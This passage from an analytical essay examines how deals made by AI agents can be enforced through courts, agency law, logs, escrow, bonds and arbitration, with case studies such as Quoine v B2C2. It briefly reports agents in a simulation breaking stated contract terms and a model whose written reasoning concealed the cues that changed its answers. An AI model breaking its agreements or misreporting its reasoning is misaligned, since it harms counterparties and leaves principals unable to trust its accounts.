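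These limits favor the judge because they assume that the parties dispute only one delivery in ten. If the parties disputed every delivery, the judge would do better than forced delivery only if each dispute cost less than 5. With every delivery disputed, even a free judge would do worse than forced delivery if it wrongly cancelled more than one good delivery in 18.

The limits also scale with the deal. The parties can spend up to $50,000 on a dispute over the tenth case if the units are thousands of dollars, but only $50 if the units are single dollars, and $50 buys very little of a lawyer's time. Many purchases by AI agents will be closer to the smaller scale.

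The example assumes that both sides know the odds at the start, that both can see when the tenth case has arisen, and that neither minds risk. If A couldn't see B's costs, it might refuse a reasonable offer to cancel. The even split matters too, since a B with more bargaining power would have invested without any enforcer. Forced delivery also assumes that B can bear the loss in the tenth case. A company with an empty account could not, unless it had posted a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if it breaches.

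### What fills the gaps between people

People sign incomplete contracts all the time without doing such calculations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example adapted from AI safety research. Engineers train a robot to carry boxes across a room and reward it for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for hitting the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid by the box would walk around it.

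The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either. But the mover knows that if they break one, the employer might deduct its price, fire them or warn other employers. They might also feel guilty. In effect, the contract has an implied term against breaking things, which comes from the law and customs around it. The employer knows this too, so the two can agree on a price per box without discussing what might be in the way.

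General rules such as "disturb as little as possible" are a poor substitute. Nobody may mind a broken vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but those same people may mind very much if the vase is sacred to them. The mover judges what the community would condemn, and can go to a lawyer or a court when the answer is unclear.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about how designers align a single AI system with human goals, and their robot had no information about social rules. Today's agents are built on language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about vases, movers and contract law and can often predict how people would fill a gap in a contract.

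But knowing a rule doesn't make an agent follow it. A mover who breaks the vase suffers for it in some way, while an AI agent has no wages to lose and may have no lasting reputation. The agents in ContractSim often broke even terms that their contracts stated outright. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought outside penalties would be hard to transfer to AI, and suggested designing systems that give an action a lower value when they predict that a community would judge it wrong. The ContractSim instruction to avoid being the first to violate the contract is a crude version of this idea.

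Human enforcement still reaches agents indirectly, because their principals can be sued, criticised and refused further business. A principal therefore has a reason to give its agent good instructions. But the principal is usually absent when a situation arises that the contract doesn't cover, and may learn about the gap only after its agent has decided what to do.

### Whether cheap drafting will make contracts complete

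If contracts have gaps because lawyers are expensive, AI might close many of those gaps. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, considers this possibility using an economic model by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, which separates the costs of writing terms from the costs of proving later that somebody broke them. In the model, even tiny writing costs make it best to leave a contract vague, however much money is at stake, but the costs of proof do not have this effect.

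Rinehart explains this with a contract that grades performance on ten levels. Adding an eleventh level between "good" and "very good" requires rules that distinguish it from the levels around it. The number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, but each new level improves the outcome in fewer cases. By contrast, the parties pay to prove only what actually happens.

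A language model can draft clauses at almost no cost, including ones for unlikely events that a human lawyer would skip. If writing costs keep contracts vague, AI should therefore make them more precise. The argument that AI will make contracts complete is weaker, because if even tiny writing costs are enough to keep a contract vague, AI would have to eliminate those costs entirely. Somebody also has to read and agree to the extra clauses.

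Several other causes of incompleteness remain even when contracts are easy to draft. Forty clauses about how carefully B must check its data won't help A if nobody can establish what B did. A supplier that fears its factory will close still has a reason not to mention the risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that complicated contracts can lead to more disputes and more mistakes by courts.

Adding detail to a contract can even make performance worse. A school that pays teachers according to test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests miss, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. If A's agent adds ten precise targets for how fast the feed arrives, B may put less effort into making sure the data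 are right.

Rinehart also thinks that logs and explanations from AI systems are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof. This seems too pessimistic about logs, since courts often rely on ordinary business records. He suspects that American courts would throw out contracts drafted by two agents, because every state prohibits non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. But he accepts that parties may write their own contracts, and UNCITRAL's model law would generally treat drafting by a party's agent as drafting by the party. This objection concerns whether agents may draft contracts, not how complete their drafts would be.

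In ContractSim, agents added contingency clauses after a prompt suggested them, but the clauses did little good. This was a small simulated market, though, and better models or prompts may well do more.

AI will probably also make renegotiation cheaper. Human firms may spend weeks on meetings and legal fees to reopen a contract, and this expense gives the original price some protection. An agent can ask for a new price every morning at almost no cost. The theory assumes that renegotiation is free, which is rather unrealistic for human firms but nearly true for two agents that can message each other at any hour. A supplier like B could then have a much more detailed contract and still refuse to invest, unless an enforcer can hold the buyer to the price.

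## The case for courts

The ideal judge in the data-feed example held the buyer to the agreed price but cancelled the deal when delivery became ruinous. Of the four candidates, courts come closest to doing both. They routinely enforce prices, and they have long-standing doctrines, such as mistake, for releasing parties from deals that went badly wrong. They can also seize a losing party's property, but an enforcer that holds only a deposit can take only that.

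When an AI agent breaks a contract, the law already lets the other side sue the agent's principal. This answers the common objection that nobody can sue an AI agent.

### What the statutes provide

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a template for American states to enact. According to the law firm Proskauer's guide, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under *Section 14*, as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comment explains that the required intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines.

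An agreement between agents must still meet the ordinary requirements for a contract. The drafters give the example of one party who emails an offer of widgets for delivery next Tuesday and another who accepts by email. The deal is unenforceable under American sales law because neither email states a quantity, and the same would be true if two agents left out the quantity.

Section 9 determines whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent, which it calls a tool, as the person's own. If a firm's computer issues a purchase order when stocks run low, the firm has ordered the goods.

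Section 10 of the act, which covers errors, gives more protection to people who deal with someone else's agent than to people who use their own. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a seller's agent. The shopper can cancel if the agent offered no chance to catch the mistake, such as a confirmation screen. To cancel, the shopper must promptly report the error, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably directs, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

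But this right covers only errors that individuals make, so it doesn't apply if the shopper's own agent orders 1,000. The shopper would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, as would the participant in Anthropic's office market whose agent bought a duplicate snowboard.

When both sides use agents, the more useful part of section 10 concerns security procedures. If the parties have agreed on a check for errors and only one side runs it, that side can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the other side would have caught by running the check. Two firms could therefore agree that their agents will read every order back before it becomes binding.

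The UNCITRAL Model Law is more explicit about modern AI. It covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. The law's official guide suggests identifying the person who used a system by factors such as who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Under article 10, a party that breaks a contract cannot escape the consequences solely because an automated system caused the breach.

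States can also enact the Model Law without its narrow protection against unexpected actions. That protection is meant for actions the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known of them, so a mediocre price wouldn't qualify. Firms that want to write their own rules could start from the European Law Institute's model terms, although the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not yet approved.

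### Why the principal is liable

Scholars disagree about why a principal should have to honour a deal it never saw. The reason matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a firm tells its agent to spend at most $10,000, and the agent signs a $50,000 contract with a supplier. If the law treats the software like an employee, the supplier has to show that the firm gave the software authority to sign, or led others to believe it had. If the software is only a tool, the firm has in effect signed the contract itself.

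Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of agency law, takes the second view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews the argument. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and must pay for losses it causes, so it needs assets. Software is not a person, however independently it operates. DeMott therefore regards an AI agent as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, not as the legal agent of either.

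DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law, which makes a principal liable if its conduct led others to reasonably believe that somebody could act for it. This would protect a supplier who could not see the agent's spending limit. Mik replies that the doctrine is unnecessary if the AI is a tool, and that it may not fit anyway, because the other side must perceive the AI and its principal as two entities. A customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of it as Amazon. This objection is convincing for a shop's own bot, but less so for a purchasing agent that approaches strangers and tells them whom it represents.

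Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, doubts that two language models can produce an agreement worth enforcing. He criticizes the theory, standard in American law schools, that a contract depends on what the parties said and did, not what they privately meant. In the classic case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted it was a joke made over drinks.

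Toomey imagines one model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replying that it's a deal. An onlooker would see an agreement, so the standard theory seems to require a court to enforce it. Toomey finds this absurd because words that nobody means to communicate may have no meaning, just as clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would have none. The usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, also assume that the parties have mental states. He concludes that the standard theory is really a rule about evidence. On this view, courts look at outward signs because people lie about what they meant, but what they meant still matters.

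In *Agentic...Zombies?*, David Hoffman, who teaches contract law at the University of Pennsylvania, largely accepts the theory but thinks it has little bearing on real disputes. Nearly every state, he points out, already has a law under which electronic agents can form contracts. In real cases, the models are also connected to people, such as a supplier that may have shipped the widgets because it relied on the deal. And if "my agent did it" were a defence, firms would deploy agents more recklessly and disclaim responsibility for whatever went wrong.

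Dan Gervais and John Nay go further in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that contract law never depended on what anyone was thinking, so an AI agent's lack of a mind changes nothing. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman says he thinks this is only partly right. Even in *Lucy*, the buyer had to believe that the seller was serious, and when a term is ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood by it.

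The disagreement is narrower in practice than in theory, because Toomey accepts that two people can agree in advance to be bound by a model's output. That would cover firms with a framework contract. The harder case is when the principals have never dealt with each other directly. Even then, each has sent out an agent to make deals and may have spent money because of the deal, which seems a good enough reason to enforce it.

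### Quoine v B2C2

Rulings on deals made by AI agents have been slow to arrive. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* reported that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. In May 2026, Hoffman was still describing the likely lawsuits as future cases. For now, the best guidance comes from decisions about simpler software.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline to a refund that its chatbot had promised, contrary to the airline's published policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. That case involved a chatbot and a human customer, while the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades with a computer program on each side.

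Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by one executive's estimate, made about 98% of the market-making trades that kept the exchange liquid. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade bitcoin against ether, another cryptocurrency. No alert went out, because alerts were turned off.

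The existing orders gradually ran out. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the thin market that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, against a going rate of about 0.04, when it had too few market orders to work from.

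B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the earlier rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The buyers did not have enough bitcoin to pay. One of them, Pulsar, owned about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's exchange had sold about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. A risk statement on its website warned that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" values, but the courts found that the statement was not part of the contract. They also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the buyers had made a mistake.

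Singapore law provides two ways out of a contract made by mistake. The contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side merely should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known, but the programs had traded around midnight with nobody watching.

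Four of the five appeal judges considered what the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the preset price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Because this period ran up to the trades, a programmer who discovers an error after writing the program and lets the program exploit it cannot claim ignorance.

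The trial judge had found that Boonen didn't, and the majority agreed. He had included the price to keep the software running in an empty market and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority also held that the buyers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. Both programs had set the price as designed, and the buyers had been wrong only in assuming the exchange would work properly.

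Jonathan Mance dissented. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what B2C2 knew when the contracts formed. Mance thought it showed that B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and would have set the trades aside because only a gross error could explain them. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority considered it artificial to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor when they had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

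Mance's test seems the better one. As he pointed out, the majority's approach would treat a programmer as knowing of a mistake only if the programmer had foreseen the particular error or believed that every trade at the preset price must be a mistake. An honest programmer who hasn't thought much about the matter will rarely have done either. Mance's test makes contracts a little less certain, but it would apply only to errors that any trader would recognise at once. A court could also protect innocent third parties, since Mance accepted that it could refuse to undo a trade once somebody else had bought the proceeds in good faith. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that these sales should prevent the trades from being undone.

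The case is mixed evidence for courts as enforcers. It shows that a court can hold a platform operator to its own terms, even when the operator controls the accounts and has already taken the money back. But the flexibility that is supposed to distinguish courts from software did not help here, because the majority enforced a price that both sides' programs had produced and no person had chosen for that market.

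### From fixed programs to language models

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. The court could trace the 10-bitcoin price to a decision by Boonen and ask him why he made it. The trial judge expected harder cases once a computer could be said "to have a mind of its own".

Suppose a principal tells an agent built on a language model to buy ether cheaply. While the principal is asleep, the agent accepts an offer at 1/250 of the market price, and its log contains a remark that the seller has probably made a mistake. The company that trained the model knows nothing of the trade, and the principal may never have thought about mistaken offers. Nobody programmed the agent to accept that price, so the majority's question about the programmer has no obvious answer.

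One solution is to treat the principal as knowing whatever its agent knew. Agency law already does this with human agents when the facts are material to their duties. DeMott thinks applying the rule to AI could simplify litigation, but she also uses it to show how far agency law might extend, since a principal could then be responsible for everything its agent processed or inferred. Mik is wary because the doctrine assumes that knowledge is held in a human brain, and information stored in a neural network is hard to extract. A remark in the log is easier to use, but courts would have to decide whether it shows that the agent "knew" anything.

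Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends only on what a reasonable trader would have thought of the price. The Model Law's optional rule on unexpected actions similarly doesn't require actual knowledge. UNCITRAL's drafters considered adding a general rule on how to establish the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left this to judges.

### What an agent's log can prove

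AI agents leave far more written evidence than most human negotiators, which ought to help courts. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record. The first shows what happened, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used, its limits and its commitments, all with times and signatures. He thinks the companies building payment and identity systems for agents are well on the way to producing this record. The second would show why the agent acted as it did, and it may not exist for most models.

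A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Hoffman cites research in which Anthropic planted cues that changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, acknowledged the cues in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Questioning the agent later doesn't solve the problem either. A human witness can try to remember, but a model composes a new explanation each time, and its explanations may differ. A deterministic program is easier to examine because an expert can rerun it on the same input and get the same result.

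Most contract claims don't depend on motive, which helps courts. A caterer that fails to deliver generally owes damages whether it cheated or ran out of ingredients. Motive matters when a party alleges bad faith or a certain kind of wilful breach, or says the other side knew of a mistake.

When a contract's wording is unclear, a court may ask what the negotiators understood or look at the parties' earlier dealings. Two agents that have met only once have no earlier dealings. Hoffman compares their situation to *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an old English case about cotton on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name and made the same trip, and nothing else showed which one the parties meant. He wonders whether such cases, now a classroom curiosity, might become common.

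Hoffman also drafts a clause that would keep reasoning logs out of arguments about what a contract means. The logs would remain available to prove fraud, authenticate the final order, or show whether an agent stayed within its authority. This division is sensible because it keeps the logs for questions about what happened, where they are most reliable, and prevents either side from using a model's later explanation as if it were a memory.

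Even with a perfect record of events, the parties can disagree about which document is the contract. After a dynamic negotiation, they may have the published terms, the agents' changes to them, two sets of logs and the platform's settings. If the published terms name a court for disputes, it may be unclear whether that provision covers the terms the agents added. Hoffman says there is no standard answer, because nobody designed a common way to keep the records. Principals could settle this in advance by naming one signed document as the contract.

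### Finding a principal who can pay

All of this assumes that the injured party knows whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) shows why that may be difficult. It describes the basic task as connecting an AI's actions to its human principal. This requires telling AIs apart, since otherwise a court might blame one person for what somebody else's agent did. In one of the paper's examples, agents built on the Qwen model consult an AI-run mapping service, which maintains that its AIs merely pass on data from users. An investigator would have to decide which system did what, and whether several agents acted so closely together that they should count as one.

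Attribution statutes make the user of a system liable, but the other side still has to prove who that user was. This is fairly easy if the agent has a registered owner or a verified payment account, but it may be impossible if the agent uses a pseudonym, pays from an anonymous wallet and then disappears. The simplest defence is to refuse to deal with agents that won't identify their principals, since a seller who skips this step may be unable to recover its losses in court.

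A known principal may also be unable to pay. Pulsar could never have handed over 3,000 bitcoin, and B2C2's lawsuit was worth bringing because B2C2 also had a contract with Quoine. The trial judge found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, which would generally have protected the bitcoin from Quoine's other creditors. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed and compared the arrangement to a deposit at a bank. B2C2 was still entitled to the proceeds, but it might have recovered only part of them if Quoine had gone bankrupt.

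Courts can protect and recover assets when they exist. The Singapore judgment describes a 2018 case in British Columbia in which a company called Copytrack mistakenly sent an investor ether instead of its own less valuable tokens. The court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover the ether even though the investor had passed it on to others. In the same year, the English High Court barred the removal of particular holdings of bitcoin and ether. Both courts acted without fully settling what kind of property cryptocurrency is.

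A principal can defeat these powers by having its agent operate through a company that owns almost nothing, because the injured party can ordinarily collect only from that company. A cautious seller would ask for payment in advance or a bond, and would need a court only if its loss exceeded that security.

### Slow courts and small deals

*Quoine* took two years and ten months from the trades to the appeal judgment, and the courts had still not decided the damages. B2C2 could justify litigating that long over 3,092 bitcoin, but few principals would do so over a $50 purchase.

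Supporters of courts usually reply that a lawsuit affects many more deals than the one in dispute. Thousands of firms can learn from a single decision who bears a loss, and most will then settle similar complaints without a lawsuit. *Moffatt* also shows that a small claim can reach a decision if the forum is cheap enough. But that case concerned a published refund policy and a promise that the customer could show to the tribunal. A disagreement over whether an agent's research report was good enough would take longer to resolve and might involve even less money.

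Small claims can also become large ones when an agent repeats an error. Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, describe several such lawsuits in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026). In one, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday, the staff take delivery and pay the invoices as usual.

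Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts the whole deal, including terms it never read. The company will say that it didn't know about the clause, and the suppliers will answer that it chose not to look. With 12,000 transactions at stake, somebody will find the dispute worth litigating.

Class actions may work even better for consumers. If a seller's terms break consumer protection law and thousands of shoppers' agents accept them, the penalties for each violation add up, and the seller may have to pay the shoppers' legal fees. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of McCormack and Hoffman's work, automation can spread a single error across thousands or millions of transactions. Courts therefore threaten a careless seller more than the size of any one order suggests.

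According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman warn that judges and regulators will use doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, and that the results are likely to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. One failed purchase could involve the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the payment processor and the companies that supplied the model and its tools. Unless their contracts already divide the risk, each may try to pass the loss to the others, and the litigation could last for years.

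McCormack is president of the American Arbitration Association, which sells an alternative to courts, so she has an interest in this conclusion. But *Quoine* supports part of it. The trial judge and four appeal judges focused on what a programmer had known, while a fifth, experienced judge thought this was the wrong question. A firm whose agent makes a similar trade today could not be sure which approach another country's courts would take.

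Class actions also don't help a buyer whose problem is unique. If an agent orders a custom logo for $200 and the design is poor, no other customer has the same complaint. The buyer has a valid claim against the seller's principal, but pursuing it in an ordinary court would probably cost more than the logo.

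## The case for escrow and arbitration

Suppose the buyer of the $200 logo had paid a neutral third party before the designer started work. If the design turned out badly, the buyer wouldn't have to find the designer or sue anybody, because the designer wouldn't have the money yet. Someone would only have to decide who gets it, and the two sides could name an arbitrator in their contract to do that. An arbitrator is a private judge who can read the brief, look at the logo and rule without waiting for a court date.

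Escrow is most attractive when nobody knows who is behind an agent, because a seller can ask even an anonymous buyer for a deposit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' agents to deal increasingly with unknown counterparties, some of them on public networks that no central authority governs.

### From deposit to release

The parties first agree on the price, the deadline, a test for acceptable work, who will hold the money and who will settle disputes. The buyer's agent then pays $200 to the holder, who confirms the payment to the designer. After that, neither side can take the money alone.

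When the designer delivers the files, the buyer has a fixed time, perhaps three days, to accept or challenge them. If the buyer accepts, the holder pays the designer. If the buyer challenges the work, the holder keeps the money while the arbitrator compares the logo with the brief. The arbitrator then tells the holder to pay the designer, refund the buyer or split the sum. If the designer misses the deadline, the holder refunds the buyer without a ruling.

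People have long used such arrangements. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares how industries handle the risk of a bad job. Online marketplaces hold buyers' payments in escrow, building contractors post performance bonds, and doctors and lawyers carry liability insurance.

The agreement must also specify what happens if the buyer doesn't respond. If silence counts as rejection, a buyer can use the logo and get the money back by ignoring the designer's messages, but if it counts as acceptance, a buyer who forgets to check the work still pays for it.

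### Presumed good unless challenged

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a design for markets where agents hire each other. The worker posts a bond before starting, and the work is accepted unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. A market with 1,000 deliveries and ten challenges therefore needs at most ten rulings.

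The challenge period matters more when the worker subcontracts. Tomašev and colleagues make each party answerable to the one that hired it, so the client claims against the contractor and the contractor claims against the subcontractor. The two challenge periods have to be coordinated, because if the contractor has three days to challenge the subcontractor's work and the client finds the fault on day five, the contractor may have to pay for a mistake it can no longer challenge.

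Blockchain engineers already trust this design with large sums. Optimistic rollups are services that process transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain and then post the results to it. Whoever posts a result puts down a deposit, anyone may dispute the result, and the loser forfeits its deposit. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading rollups secured over $30 billion in February 2025. The major ones allow about seven days for a challenge, mainly because Ethereum's community expects to overcome even a powerful attempt to block challengers within that time. A longer period makes such attempts more expensive but delays every settlement. These disputes are easier to settle than most, though, because a computer can work out which result is correct.

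For AI agents, the right length for a dispute window depends on whether the agent or its principal has to react. An agent may need only minutes to test a data feed, while its principal may be away until Monday. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, lets the agent flag a problem, but the flag expires unless the principal confirms it in time. Only the principal can file a binding dispute, which requires a fee. This protects principals from agents that start disputes too readily, but it makes the seller wait longer.

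### How large the bond should be

In the data-feed example, B spends 60 preparing a feed worth 100 to A, and delivery costs nothing in nine cases out of ten and 150 in the tenth. Suppose A puts a price of 85 in escrow, and B posts a bond that goes to A if B fails to deliver. A can no longer bargain the price down after B has spent the 60, because B can collect the 85 by delivering.

In the tenth case, B would spend 150 to deliver, collect 85 and recover its bond, for a loss of 65. If it walks away, it loses only the bond, so it walks away when the bond is below 65. This is the better outcome because delivery would cost 50 more than the feed is worth, and the parties get the ideal surplus of 30. If the bond is above 65, B delivers despite the waste, and the surplus is 25.

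| B's bond | What B does in the tenth case | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | walks away | 13.50 | 16.50 | 30 |
| 15 | walks away and pays A 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 50 | walks away and pays A 50 | 18.50 | 11.50 | 30 |
| 80 | delivers at a loss of 65 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

B knows its own costs and decides whether to give up the bond, so nobody has to prove that the tenth case has arisen, and the parties avoid the expense of a dispute. The ideal judge would have needed evidence of B's costs, which A might never see.

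A bond of zero works in this example only because delivery costs either nothing or 150. In general, B delivers whenever delivery costs less than 85 plus the bond. It should deliver whenever delivery costs less than 100, the feed's value to A. A bond of 15 makes the two limits equal. If delivery cost 90, B would not deliver without a bond, even though the feed is worth more than that to A. A bond of 50 would make B deliver even at a cost of 120, wasting 20.

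The best bond therefore equals what A would lose from non-delivery after getting its 85 back. A court awarding damages would usually aim for the same sum. A has a reason to exaggerate this loss, but the price of a replacement gives a fair estimate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar penalty, under which an agent that defaults on a task may have to pay the difference if the client auctions the task again and the new price is higher.

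A bond that is too large does less harm if the holder accepts a joint instruction to cancel. With a bond of 80, B would pay up to 65 to be released in the tenth case, and A would accept anything above 15, so they could split the 50 that cancelling saves.

### Whether anyone can verify delivery

These calculations assume that someone can tell whether B delivered. If nobody can, B could instead send old or invented data in the tenth case. If the data pass the test, B collects 85 and keeps its bond. A, in turn, is tempted to take a good feed and call it worthless. Software can easily check that a feed arrived on time and in the right format, but checking that the figures are right may require a second source.

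Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If a task is too subjective or too expensive to check, the agent should split it into smaller parts until each has a suitable test. This suits software, where automated tests can catch many faults, much better than it suits a "compelling logo", which Tomašev and colleagues give as an example of a highly subjective task that typically needs human feedback. A buyer's agent can check a logo's file type, dimensions and delivery date, but an ugly logo can pass all three tests. An arbitrator then has to judge the design, and how well the escrow protects the parties depends on how well that person judges.

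### The Legal Context Protocol

An arbitrator also needs to know what the parties agreed to. On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association, a century-old non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. The protocol is an open standard for recording the terms of agents' deals.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to record the terms of a sale. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms and computes a fingerprint from them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The agent checks this code against the fingerprint the seller quoted. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later produces a less generous refund policy, the buyer can show that only its own copy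 matches the record.

The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol makes it possible to prove what an agreement was but "does not make an agreement enforceable." The protocol does not write the terms, hold money or settle disputes. McCormack, then the association's chief executive, added in its May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't address agents' mistakes or whether an agent had authority to make the deal.

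The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft of the specification, only requires a seller to publish a small file with a link to its terms. The fingerprint, signatures, escrow and dispute resolution are all optional. This makes the protocol easy to adopt, but a buyer can't assume that a seller who uses it has agreed to arbitrate anything.

The founding contributors include Google, IBM, the payments company Circle, the retailer Wayfair and several blockchain networks. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may invest in assets it covers, notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase are absent, although they lead some of the largest protocols for agents' purchases and payments. It also notes that nothing compels sellers to join. They would bear the cost now but benefit only when a dispute arose.

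McCormack describes the association as a neutral convener with no commercial stake in how many transactions take place, but it does have a stake in how many disputes come to arbitration. In the same podcast, McCormack says the association is working on the expertise this market's disputes will require and may need to offer new services. On the Legal Context Protocol website, one draft example of the file that sellers publish names the association's arbitration rules and links to its catalogue of services. Integra Ledger also has a business in this field. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reposts a press release in which the company says its software gives agents access to dispute resolution.

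This is a reason to be careful with the promoters' account of competing protocols, but not to reject the standard, since the parties can name any arbitrator or none. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* states that none of the more than twenty protocols for agents' purchases deals with transactions that go wrong. That seems too strong, since Hua and colleagues describe an earlier protocol from the company Virtuals that uses escrow and checks the work against the agreed terms.

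### Collecting more than the deposit

An arbitrator can direct an escrow holder to release a $200 deposit but cannot seize a bank account. If the award exceeds the deposit and the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce it. Most countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions. One exception is an invalid arbitration agreement, so a principal might argue that its agent had no authority to give up the right to go to court. The ADRP draft would make this harder to argue, because each principal signs the arbitration terms when it deploys its agent.

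A small deal needs a very cheap ruling, and an hour of a qualified person's time may well cost more than the logo. AI could lower this cost. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched an AI arbitrator, so far for two-party construction cases that rely only on documents. But courts can object to how an arbitrator reached a decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and its *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that experts see AI leading to more challenges to awards.

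Escrow makes such challenges less likely in small cases because the loser, rather than the winner, has to sue. Once the holder has paid out, the loser needs a court to get the money back, and few people would sue over $200. This helps a party that won fairly, but it leaves the victim of a bad ruling with little practical recourse.

Hua and colleagues recommend escrow for tasks that put only the fee at risk, such as writing a report, but consider it insufficient when the agent receives the client's money before anyone can check the result. The harm can also be far larger than any deposit, as when a travel agency's agent sends a family's passports to a fraudster.

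For riskier tasks, an escrow scheme can add an underwriter, a firm that agrees to reimburse specified losses in return for a premium. The underwriter may also require collateral from the agent's provider. Suppose a principal gives a trading agent $10,000 to invest and pays a fee of $100. If there is a 1% chance that the agent loses everything in a way the policy covers, the premium has to be at least $100 to cover the expected loss, which is as much as the fee. Some principals will then decide to do the trading themselves. Pricing is also difficult for a new kind of agent, because the underwriter has little record of past losses. To recover losses above the policy's limit, the principal still has to sue whoever was behind the agent.

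### Tactical challenges, failed holders and idle money

A buyer can misuse a challenge even when the work is good. Suppose A and B have each posted a bond of 15, the winner takes the loser's bond, and B has delivered a good feed. If A challenges it and the panel wrongly agrees, A gains 100, its own 85 plus B's bond, and still has the data. If the panel rules correctly, A loses 15. A false challenge is therefore profitable on average if the panel wrongly sides with A more than 13% of the time.

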